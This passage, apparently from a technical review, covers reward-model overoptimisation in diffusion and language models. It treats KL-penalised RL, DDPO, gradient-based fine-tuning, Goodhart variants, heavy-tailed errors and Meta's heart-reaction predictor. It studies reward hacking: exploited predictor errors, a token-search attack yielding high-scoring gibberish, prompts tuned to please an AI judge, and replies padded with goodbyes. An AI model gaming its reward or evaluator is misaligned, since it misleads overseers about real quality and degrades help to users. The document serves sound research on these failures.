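Reinforcement learning uses the predicted rating itself as the reward. With the KL penalty from the first section, the aim is to maximise

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The toy example in the first section relied on the formula for the best possible policy, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

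where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms of the second formula gives $R = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_0) + \beta \log Z$, and putting this into the first gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the maximum is at $\pi = \pi^*$.

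*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the optimum as an application of Bayes' rule, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. SteerLM 2.0's target is the same formula with $\log P(a \mid x,y)$ as the reward and $\beta = 1$. Because a probability can't exceed 1, this reward can't exceed zero.

An ordinary predicted rating enters the exponential directly, so overrating an output by $e$ points multiplies its odds against every other output by $\exp(e/\beta)$. A real quality gain of $e$ points would have the same effect. An error of half a point multiplies the odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 0.5$ and by 148 when $\beta = 0.1$.

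A predictor with several outputs also needs a way to combine them into one reward. For reinforcement learning with its own predictor, *HelpSteer2* used 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. About three quarters of the weight falls on helpfulness and correctness, whose ratings largely overlap.

The formula for $\pi^*$ describes where training should end up. To get there, a policy gradient method samples outputs from the current policy and estimates

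$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Fine-tuning computes the parameter change that would make each output more likely and multiplies it by that output's reward. The predictor only has to return a number, so a person or ordinary software could take its place.

### DDPO for image models

Applying this to a diffusion model takes some extra work. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes a little of it at each step until an image is left. Many sequences of steps can lead to the same image, so nobody can readily compute the probability of the finished picture, and the gradient above needs that probability. Black and colleagues avoid the problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. A step draws the next, slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ from a normal distribution around a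 mean that the network computes, and the probability of that draw is easy to calculate. Their method, DDPO (denoising diffusion policy optimisation), uses

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r(x_0,c)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c)\right],$$

where $c$ is the prompt and $x_0$ the finished image. Only the finished image gets a rating, and all fifty steps that led to it share the credit or the blame.

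The aesthetic experiments used the LAION predictor as the reward and the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The model produced images in batches of 256. The team subtracted each prompt's running average from its rewards and divided by the running standard deviation, so an image of a wolf counted as good only if it scored above the recent average for wolves. In the more successful version of DDPO, the team used each batch for four updates. A clipping rule kept any one batch from changing the probability of a denoising step by much, but nothing limited the total change over many batches.

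The fine-tuning also used no KL penalty ($\beta = 0$ in the formula), so the optimum is whatever image the predictor scores highest. To stop short of that optimum, the team looked through the saved models and picked the last one before the images began to deteriorate.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with a method close to best-of-n. In each round, this method generated 10,000 images, discarded the lowest-scoring 90% for each prompt and trained on the rest. If the model learned perfectly, each round would make every surviving image ten times as likely. DDPO reached higher scores for the same number of images. Some of its advantage could come from training on much more recently generated samples, but the filtering method still scored lower when the team made its rounds smaller and more frequent.

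Any policy gradient method is slowed by the fact that it can only reinforce what the model already produces. In another of the team's experiments, the starting model never generated an image of a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have achieved nothing, and the model improved only because it learned from other animals and activities. Similarly, if the predictor badly overrates a type of image, that error has no influence until the model generates something like it.

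### Backpropagation through the predictor

As *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) points out, nobody can differentiate a human preference, but a neural network that imitates one is differentiable. Backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients in neural networks, can therefore start at the predicted rating, pass through the predictor to the image, and continue through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters:

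$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\,\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}.$$

This suits images better than text, because an image can change by a tiny amount while a word can't.

Memory is the main obstacle to running the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation*, Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues (2023) estimate that storing every intermediate value for all the steps would take about a terabyte. Their method, AlignProp, halves this by training small added matrices instead of the full network, and reduces it to 15 gigabytes by recomputing most intermediate values instead of storing them. When they ran the gradient through the whole chain, the model collapsed within two epochs and generated the same image for every prompt. AlignProp therefore picks a random number of steps between 0 and 50 for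 each update and runs the gradient back only that far.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) introduces a similar method called DRaFT. In the paper's tests, running the gradient through the full chain beat reinforcement learning. But the gradients could explode, and running them through only the last few steps worked substantially better. Using just the last step gave the best reward for the available compute. A variant, DRaFT-LV, adds fresh noise to the finished image, removes it again, and uses the extra gradients to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate. Prabhudesai and colleagues got the opposite result with a different reward. After 100 epochs, using a single step reached 2.91, while using a random number of steps reached 3.30. Short chains may learn faster while longer ones eventually reach higher rewards, which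 would explain both results, but the setups differ in too many ways to be sure.

Both methods are far quicker than DDPO at raising the predicted rating. Clark and colleagues obtained corrected DDPO results from its authors, whose original code had a bug, and these show DDPO reaching an aesthetic score of 7.4 after 50,000 scored images. They report that DRaFT maximises the aesthetic score more than 200 times faster. Prabhudesai and colleagues put AlignProp's advantage in data at 25 times, and after 100 epochs their models had these mean scores:

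| Method | Training animals | New animals |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, before fine-tuning | 5.73 | 5.64 |
| Reward-weighted training | 6.21 | 6.04 |
| DDPO | 7.18 | 6.82 |
| AlignProp | 8.94 | 8.71 |

About 96% of AlignProp's gain in aesthetic score carried over to animals it hadn't trained on. If part of the gain came from exploiting the predictor rather than from better images, that part probably carried over too. People preferred AlignProp's images to DDPO's for quality 82% of the time, but both models in that test had trained on a reward learned from human comparisons, not on the aesthetic score. The result therefore doesn't show that images scoring 8.94 for aesthetics look better than images scoring 7.18.

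### Why gradients find weak points quickly

DDPO obtains only a predicted rating for each image. Backpropagation also computes how that rating would respond to a small change in each of the numbers that make up the image. A 512 × 512 colour image has 786,432 of these numbers, so measuring the same responses by changing one number at a time would take 786,432 more ratings.

Nobody trained the predictor to get those slopes right. Its training data constrain its ratings of particular images but barely constrain how the rating changes as an image moves away from them, and in most directions no rated image is nearby to correct a mistake. If the rating rises in some direction for a bad reason, the gradient points that way immediately, even when the starting model would almost never have produced the resulting image by chance. People who construct adversarial examples, inputs altered to fool a neural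 network, follow gradients in the same way, and Clark and colleagues list generating adversarial examples among DRaFT's uses. DRaFT can change images only through the generator's parameters, so it can't make arbitrary changes to individual pixels, which rules out some ways of fooling the predictor.

The LAION predictor's rating is $w \cdot e(y) + b$, so its slope with respect to the embedding $e(y)$ is $w$ for every image. Each update therefore pushes the image in the same direction in CLIP's embedding space, whatever the prompt. This may partly explain why Clark and colleagues observed that all their methods first improved the images and then collapsed to very similar ones.

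*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison, using the same aesthetic predictor to train with DDPO, DRaFT and the earlier method ReFL. DRaFT and ReFL, which use the predictor's gradient, reached high scores, but their images became much less diverse and matched the prompts much less closely. DDPO never reached comparable scores but also lost diversity quickly, so avoiding the predictor's gradient doesn't prevent the loss of diversity.

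Two methods that both use the predictor's gradient can reach similar aesthetic scores but differ widely in how well their images suit the prompts. Kang and colleagues' method applies the gradient to one denoising step at a time, with a KL penalty and a store of earlier samples. In a test with a limited number of true aesthetic scores, it reached 7.87, compared with 7.80 for a version of Uehara and colleagues' method that also uses gradients and a KL penalty. On ImageReward, a separate model that scores how well images suit their prompts, Kang and colleagues' method scored 1.14 and the other scored −1.69.

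### The four routes compared

The table gives the largest factor by which each route can raise the probability of one output, assuming training reaches its target. For policy gradients, $d$ is the output's predicted rating minus the starting policy's average predicted rating.

| Route | What the predictor supplies | Largest factor | Speed at raising the predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-conditioned fine-tuning | A label | $1/P(v \mid x)$ (inferred) | Probably slowest (inferred) |
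| Best-of-n, then training | A ranking | $n$ in each round (follows from the mathematics) | A similar filtering method was slower than DDPO (measured on images) |
| Policy gradient | A score | $\exp(d/\beta)$, or no limit without a penalty (follows from the mathematics) | Slower than backpropagation (measured on images) |
| Backpropagation | A score and its slopes | No limit in DRaFT or AlignProp (inferred from their objectives) | Fastest (measured on images) |

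The measured differences all come from versions of Stable Diffusion, mostly with one aesthetic predictor and short lists of animals. They are also differences in speed, and a method that reaches a high score sooner may do no more damage at that score than a slower one. *HelpSteer2* uses the same text predictor for attribute-conditioned fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and a method that trains on the best and worst of ten responses, but it compares the results on general benchmarks, which don't measure how much each method exploited the predictor's errors. For language models, the order in the table therefore rests mainly on the mathematics.

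## Why optimisation magnifies prediction errors

A predictor can be right on average and still overrate most of the outputs that training favours. An output can get a high predicted rating because it is good or because the predictor has overrated it, and any method that pushes towards high predicted ratings will favour both kinds. Two calculations show when this only wastes effort and when it does harm. Both assume that the raters judge perfectly ($H = U$), so all errors come from the predictor.

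### Picking the highest score

Suppose the predicted rating is $R = U + e$, where $U$ is the intended value and $e$ is the prediction error. The two are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor is unbiased because its error on a random output averages zero.

Suppose an output gets a predicted rating of 3. $U$ and $e$ have the same distribution and count equally towards the total, so on average each contributes half of it:

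$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid R] = \frac{R}{2}.$$

Best-of-n sampling routinely produces such scores. The highest of 100 standard normal draws is about 2.51 on average, and $R$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the highest-rated of 100 outputs has an expected predicted rating of about 3.55. Its expected intended value is about 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error.

More sampling improves results for users, but a developer who relied on the predicted rating would expect twice the actual improvement. With 1,000 samples, the expected predicted rating is 4.58 and the expected intended value is 2.29.

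Gao and colleagues give the general version. When both quantities are normal with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid R] = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(U)}{\operatorname{Var}(U) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}\,R.$$

If the errors had four times the variance of the intended value, users would get a fifth of the predicted gain. The fraction can be small but never negative, so independent noise of this kind can't explain why a policy gets worse.

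### A feature that harms in excess

Now let $q$ stand for an answer's accuracy and $f$ for its length, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average. They are independent standard normals, with

$$R = q + 0.5f, \qquad U = q - 0.5f^2.$$

The predictor adds half a point for each standard deviation of extra length. The intended value falls when an answer is unusually long or short, slowly at first and then faster. On samples from the starting policy, this predictor looks slightly better than the first one, because its ratings correlate with the intended value at 0.73, compared with 0.71 for the first.

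The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's probability by $\exp(R/\beta)$, as the previous section showed. Write $\lambda$ for $1/\beta$, so that a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation. (The toy example in the first section used the same letter for the penalty weight, which runs the other way.) Multiplying a standard normal density by $\exp(\lambda q)$ moves its mean to $\lambda$ and leaves its spread alone. The mean of $q$ therefore becomes $\lambda$ and the mean of $f$ becomes $0.5\lambda$. The average of $f^2$ is its variance plus its squared mean, which gives

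$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 1.25\lambda, \qquad \mathbb{E}[U] = \lambda - 0.5 - 0.125\lambda^2, \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = 0.625\lambda^2.$$

| λ | Mean length $f$ | Mean predicted rating | Mean intended value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 10 | −0.5 | 40 |

The policy improves up to $\lambda = 4$. By $\lambda = 8$, the predicted rating has doubled again, but the intended value has fallen back to its starting level. Each extra unit of $\lambda$ adds one point of accuracy, but the harm from the length it adds keeps growing, and beyond $\lambda = 4$ that harm exceeds the benefit of the extra accuracy. Length never accounts for more than a fifth of the gain in predicted rating, so a developer who broke the reward down by feature would still find that most of the gain came from accuracy.

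At $\lambda = 8$ the average answer is four standard deviations longer than the starting average. The starting policy writes a longer answer than that about 3 times in 100,000. If raters had scored 21,362 of its answers, the number of responses *HelpSteer2* kept, they would on average have seen fewer than one that long. The predictor could hardly have learned from their ratings that such answers are bad.

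### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording today is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which they called regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The first calculation is a case of regressional Goodhart, in which the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone, and suggests that this variant is the easiest to overcome because Bayes' rule corrects for it. Here the correction would be to halve every predicted rating, which fixes the forecast but leaves the same output ranked highest. The correction changes the choice only when the predictor is more reliable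 for some outputs than for others. For example, a rating of 3 with an error variance of 1 shrinks to 1.5, while a rating of 2 with an error variance of 0.25 shrinks to 1.6 and so ranks higher.

The long answers are an example of extremal Goodhart. Optimisation moves the policy out of the range where the measure and the goal were correlated and into one where their relationship is different. *Embedded Agency* compares this to extrapolating beyond the data, and notes that the relationship can change sharply and with little warning.

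In causal Goodhart, the measure and the goal are correlated but raising the measure doesn't raise the goal, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) explains. Gao and colleagues suggest a case in which informative answers are both longer and better. A predictor trained on such answers may learn to reward length, and fine-tuning against it would then produce longer answers that are no more informative. The last variant, adversarial Goodhart, requires an agent that deliberately games the measure. Gao and colleagues didn't expect to see it in their experiments because their GPT-3 series models weren't capable enough, and they warned that their results might not extrapolate to models that are.

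### The 2022 measurements

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of overoptimisation in language models. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and called its score the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy. The proxies were trained on comparisons instead of ratings, but neither calculation above depends on which kind of data produced the score.

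The gold reward first rose and then fell. The team described it as a function of $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, with one formula for best-of-n sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$G_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad G_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ by method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how quickly the gold reward rises and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero, which is at $d = a/(2b)$ for best-of-n and $\log d = a/b - 1$ for reinforcement learning.

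In the second calculation, the policy's gain in intended value follows the best-of-n formula exactly. The gain is $d(1.26 - 0.2d)$, which peaks at $d = 3.16$, or a KL divergence of 10. Any harm that grows with the square of $d$ would produce the same curve, so the match doesn't show that Gao and colleagues' proxies failed by overrating some feature like length.

The best-of-n formula also held up on data collected after it was chosen. The team chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, a KL divergence of about 6, and then ran the experiment with 60,000 samples, a divergence of about 10. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable. Its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it probably fails for very small changes to the policy. The team found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score.

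Larger proxies were safer to optimise against. The constant $b$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, roughly with the logarithm of its parameter count, while for reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ fitted every size. Gao and colleagues interpret $b$ mostly as extremal Goodhart, and attribute the regressional part to the gap between $a$ and the steeper slope of the proxy's own score. If so, a larger proxy extrapolates better. This is plausible, but the curves can't separate the causes directly.

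Policy size mattered less than the team expected, though they compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, which is too few to establish a trend. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

The results also show that KL divergence is a limited measure of how much optimisation has taken place. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, but the two methods looked much more alike when the team plotted gold reward against proxy reward. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward achievable at a given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping the training early, and it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. The team cautions that the result for the KL penalty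 may depend on their training settings.

### How far more data helps

More training data also delayed the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons helped, and larger proxies usually improved faster. Using four times as much data raised the gold reward substantially, but going over the same data four times made no difference to it.

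Aouad and colleagues returned to the question in September 2026 with current models. Their gold reward comes from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and their proxies have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach by choosing among up to 8,192 responses. The peak grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, 500 times as many comparisons would raise it by 40%.

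They also derive this rate from a simplified model in which each response has an independent, normally distributed reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. For any policy with a KL divergence of at most $K$,

$$\text{gain in gold reward} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. The $K$ in the bound accounts for the $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ in the older curves. The data limit comes from another selection argument. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and about the rest the policy knows nothing, so it can't expect to do better than the best of those $2M$. For normal variables, the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The team concludes that developers should let the divergence grow in line with $\log(pM)$. By that rule, doubling the data justifies only about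 0.7 more KL divergence.

The experimental fit is good but less decisive than the derivation suggests. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, too close to tell apart. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. When the team added realistic noise, which flipped about a third of the labels, the fit fell to between 94.7% and 96.3%, and plain $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The gold reward is still a model, and the team reweighted or selected sampled responses instead of training a policy. The theory also predicts that the gain levels off rather than declines, because a predictor that makes ideal use of its data is right on average even about the outputs it scores highest. The fall in Gao and colleagues' curves must therefore come from predictors that use their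 data less well.

Data helps so slowly partly because of where it comes from. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) presents a stylised model in which the starting policy nearly always writes a good output, and many different bad outputs share a small probability $\epsilon$. The predictor overrates all the bad outputs, so strong optimisation favours them, as in the toy example in the first section.

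Correctly labelling samples from the starting policy is an inefficient way to fix the predictor, because almost all of the samples are the good output. With 1,000 bad outputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, the paper's theorem implies that even 186,000 labels would, with 95% probability, leave about a dozen or more of the bad outputs uncorrected. This assumes that correcting the predictor on one output doesn't improve its predictions on the others. Neural networks generalise between similar outputs, so the number left uncorrected should be lower in practice, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

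### Errors with heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move, does not limit the damage from prediction errors when extreme errors are common enough. Let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that an output of the starting policy has a predicted rating above $t$. The distribution of predicted ratings is heavy-tailed if $\bar F(t)$ falls more slowly than every exponential, that is, if $e^{st}\bar F(t)$ goes to infinity for every $s > 0$. A heavy-tailed prediction error gives the predicted ratings a heavy tail even if the intended value has a light one.

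Their proof builds a policy that behaves almost exactly as before, but gives the outputs rated above $t$ a total probability of $c/t$. Those outputs are worth at least $t$ each, so the mean predicted rating rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)}.$$

With an exponential tail, the logarithm equals $t$, and the penalty stays near $c$ however large $t$ is. With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like $t^2/2$, so the penalty increases as the outputs become more extreme. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, and the penalty approaches zero as $t$ increases.

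Suppose the starting policy's predicted rating exceeds $t$ with probability $\bar F(t) = t^{-3}$ for $t \geq 1$. A policy that produces outputs rated above 1,000 just 1% of the time raises the mean predicted rating by about 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the threshold to 100,000 and lowering the frequency to 0.01% gives the same gain at a divergence of 0.0024. Users would notice almost no difference, because at least 99.99% of the outputs come from the same range as before. If the intended value has a light tail, its mean barely changes when the divergence is this close to zero, even though the mean predicted rating has risen by 15.

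The formula for the optimal policy also fails when the tails are heavy. The average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the starting policy is then infinite for every $\beta$, so no finite constant $Z$ can make the probabilities sum to 1. However strong the penalty, no policy is optimal, because another always does better.

This result shows only that policies with high reward and no real gain exist at negligible divergence, and training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training would let both the reward and the divergence grow, which could bring real gains as well. They also note that a bounded reward removes the problem. SteerLM's predictor writes each rating as a digit from 0 to 9, so it can't have a heavy tail in this sense, whereas the output of the linear layer in *HelpSteer2* has no built-in limit. But a bound doesn't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. The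 toy example in the first section had rewards between 0 and 1, and optimisation still filled the policy with bad outputs.

### Light tails and dependent errors

If the error $e$ is light-tailed and independent of the intended value $U$, weakening the penalty keeps raising the intended value, without limit if $U$ is unbounded. Because $R = U + e$, the factor $\exp(R/\beta)$ is the product of $\exp(U/\beta)$ and $\exp(e/\beta)$, so the policy's distribution of $U$ is exactly what it would be with no error. The error's tail has to fall faster than any exponential for the optimum to exist at every $\beta$. The first calculation is the simplest case of this result.

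Independence between the error and the intended value $U$ is a strong assumption. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is unbiased and light-tailed for every value of $U$, but only outputs with $U$ between −1 and 1 have any error. Very high ratings then come almost entirely from mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and the intended value stops rising. They put its limit at 0. The limit should be 1, because the better mediocre outputs need less error to reach a given rating, but the correction doesn't change their conclusion.

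The second calculation shows that dependence between the error and the intended value can make the policy worse, not just stop it from improving. The predicted ratings are exactly normal, so the reward has no heavy tail. The policy still deteriorates because the same feature that raises the error lowers the intended value. Kwa and colleagues think this general kind of dependence explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, although they can't rule out heavy tails in OpenAI's unpublished reward models.

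*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls these outcomes weak Goodhart, when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and strong Goodhart, when it is harmful. In the paper's formal setting, the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which one occurs. The second calculation also produces strong Goodhart, but by a different mechanism.

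### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences that a Llama chat model wrote. The smaller model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text. Starling's scores on random text had one outlier and heavier tails than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether they were heavy-tailed in the technical sense.

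Random sampling reveals little about outputs rarer than one in 30,000, so the team also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that produced the best sequence from this search 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 in reward, despite a KL divergence of 13.35 from the Llama model. Best-of-n sampling would need about 1.7 million samples to reach that divergence.

Light-tailed scores suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and a stronger search might have found something worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think so in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They agree that common open reward models look roughly light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they also describe TOMPA, an attack that searches directly over tokens and finds nonsensical text with abnormally high scores.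 A few such outputs don't establish the shape of the tail, but a sample of ordinary text would miss outputs of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues created heavy tails artificially to test their effect. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy against a small reward model and checked its outputs with a stronger one that they didn't use in training. Before each update, they raised the size of the reward to a power of 1, 6, 8 or 10, keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of outputs but makes extreme scores far more extreme. With the higher powers and an ordinary KL penalty, the training reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. Replacing the KL divergence with a measure that penalises large probability ratios more heavily prevented the collapse.

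Best-of-n sampling uses only the ranking, so it would have picked the same outputs under every one of those powers, but it is still vulnerable to heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that accepts any output with a predicted rating above a threshold. If the error is independent of the intended value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean intended value of the accepted outputs returns to its starting level as the threshold rises, because a very high predicted rating then nearly always comes from a huge error on an ordinary output.

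Papers differ in what they mean by a heavy tail. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) studies rewards with a maximum of 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score close to that maximum. Other papers use the term for nearly the opposite case, where a few responses have enormous scores.

### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues' Proxy Compression Hypothesis is a broader account of reward hacking. People judge an output by many features at once, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a single score, so outputs of very different quality can score the same. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards outputs that score highly without being of high quality. The policy and the evaluator also adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, which can preserve their shared blind spots.

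The second calculation contains compression of this sort. The predictor gives a rating of 2 both to an answer with $q = 2$ and average length and to an answer with $q = 0$ that is four standard deviations longer than average. Their intended values are 2 and −8. The tie itself does no harm, because optimisation multiplies both answers' probabilities by the same factor and leaves their ratio unchanged. The harm comes from the predictor's wrong weight on length. The intended value is also a single number computed from the same two features, and a predictor that computed it would cause no harm.

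Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that compression alone doesn't prove that hacking must occur, because a single score can perfectly represent the ordering that a task requires. Wang and colleagues describe hacking as an inevitable consequence of optimisation under information bottlenecks, but their statement of the hypothesis gives no conditions from which that would follow. An imperfect score also doesn't always make the true reward rise and then fall. Wahi cites 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that under methods such as best-of-n, the true reward can also improve steadily, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

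Overoptimisation can occur without all three parts of the hypothesis. Gao and colleagues kept each proxy fixed while they optimised against it, so the evaluator could not adapt, yet the gold reward still fell. Their comparison of policy sizes also does not support the claim that hacking gets worse as models get more capable, although it covered only two sizes and both models are now old.

The hypothesis is more useful for connecting failures that would otherwise look unrelated. Wahi reports a production case in which an automatic search revised a model's prompt to score better with an AI judge. The share of answers whose rationale the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0% because the new prompt copied the vocabulary the judge favoured, while the system's precision in identifying defects stayed the same. The model's parameters had not changed, but a fine-tuned policy shows the same pattern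 when it exploits a predictor. Testing the hypothesis would require measuring an evaluator's compression before training and showing that the measurement predicts how much hacking follows.

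## When the model learns features that accompany high ratings

A predictor learns which features of an output accompany high ratings, but its training data rarely show which of those features people were responding to. The predictor therefore rewards features that are common among highly rated outputs, and fine-tuning makes the policy produce them more often, even where they have no value. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists response length and sycophancy among the features that reward models often exploit.

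Suppose a chatbot sends a million replies and users mark some of them with a heart. Users tend to do this when a conversation has ended well, and replies at that point often contain the word "bye", though users don't care about the word itself.

| Where the reply comes | Replies | Replies with "bye" | Share that get a heart |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the natural end of a conversation | 50,000 | 5,000 | 0.25% |
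| Anywhere else | 950,000 | 2,000 | 0.092% |

About 0.1% of all replies get a heart, compared with 0.2% of replies that contain "bye", because most goodbyes come at the end of a conversation. A predictor that relied on the word alone would score a goodbye in the middle of a conversation more than twice as high as it should.

A predictor that reads the whole conversation could do better, but it would have to learn from misplaced goodbyes. The 2,000 of these in the table would get about two hearts if the word had no effect and about four if it doubled the chance of a heart. That difference is too small to detect reliably from one such sample.

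### Meta's Love predictor

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a reply to add a Love reaction, a heart emoji, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) treated these reactions as ratings. They collected a million examples, each with a reply, up to ten earlier turns of the conversation and a label for whether the reply got a heart. They oversampled replies with hearts to make up 10% of the data, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict the probability of a heart.

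On 5,000 later conversations, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that a random reply with a heart had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random reply without one. The two replies usually come from different conversations, so a predictor can do well just by recognising the kind of conversation in which people give hearts. Hearts did cluster in certain kinds, such as recommendations, personal writing and chats where users bonded with the AI. Fine-tuning depends on differences between replies to the same prompt, which the AUROC doesn't isolate.

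Han and colleagues tested a related worry on a public Anthropic dataset in which people had chosen the better of two responses. They kept one response at random from each pair and trained a classifier to predict whether it had won or lost. The classifier was only 3% less accurate than a standard reward model at picking the better of two responses. But each prompt was equally likely to keep its winner or its loser, so the label was independent of the prompt. On Meta's platform, hearts depend heavily on the conversation, so the experiment leaves out the main difficulty.

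The policy was a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. It wrote four replies to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score, with a KL penalty to limit drift. The helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and the safety reward 0.3 in every run, while the Love predictor's weight was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness reward apparently didn't score the replies used to train the model to earn hearts.

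Meta then assigned users at random to one of the three models, with at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the Love predictor | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean Love score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in live Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Mean helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
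| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million prompts to about 1,100 for the moderate model and 1,280 for the aggressive one. The moderate model's gain is uncertain, with a published 95% interval of 0.7% to 18.7%. That calculation treats every prompt as independent, but some people send many prompts and leave many hearts, so the true interval is probably wider and could include zero. The aggressive model's gain is much more secure, with an interval of 19% to 37%.

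Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the scores come from a reward model trained on comparisons, and such a scale has no natural zero. Differences between scores are easier to interpret. If the scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, the 0.25 gap between the baseline and aggressive models implies that people would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time. That would be a modest loss, but it is another prediction, because the helpfulness figures don't come from people rating the new replies.

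### Goodbyes and a warmer tone

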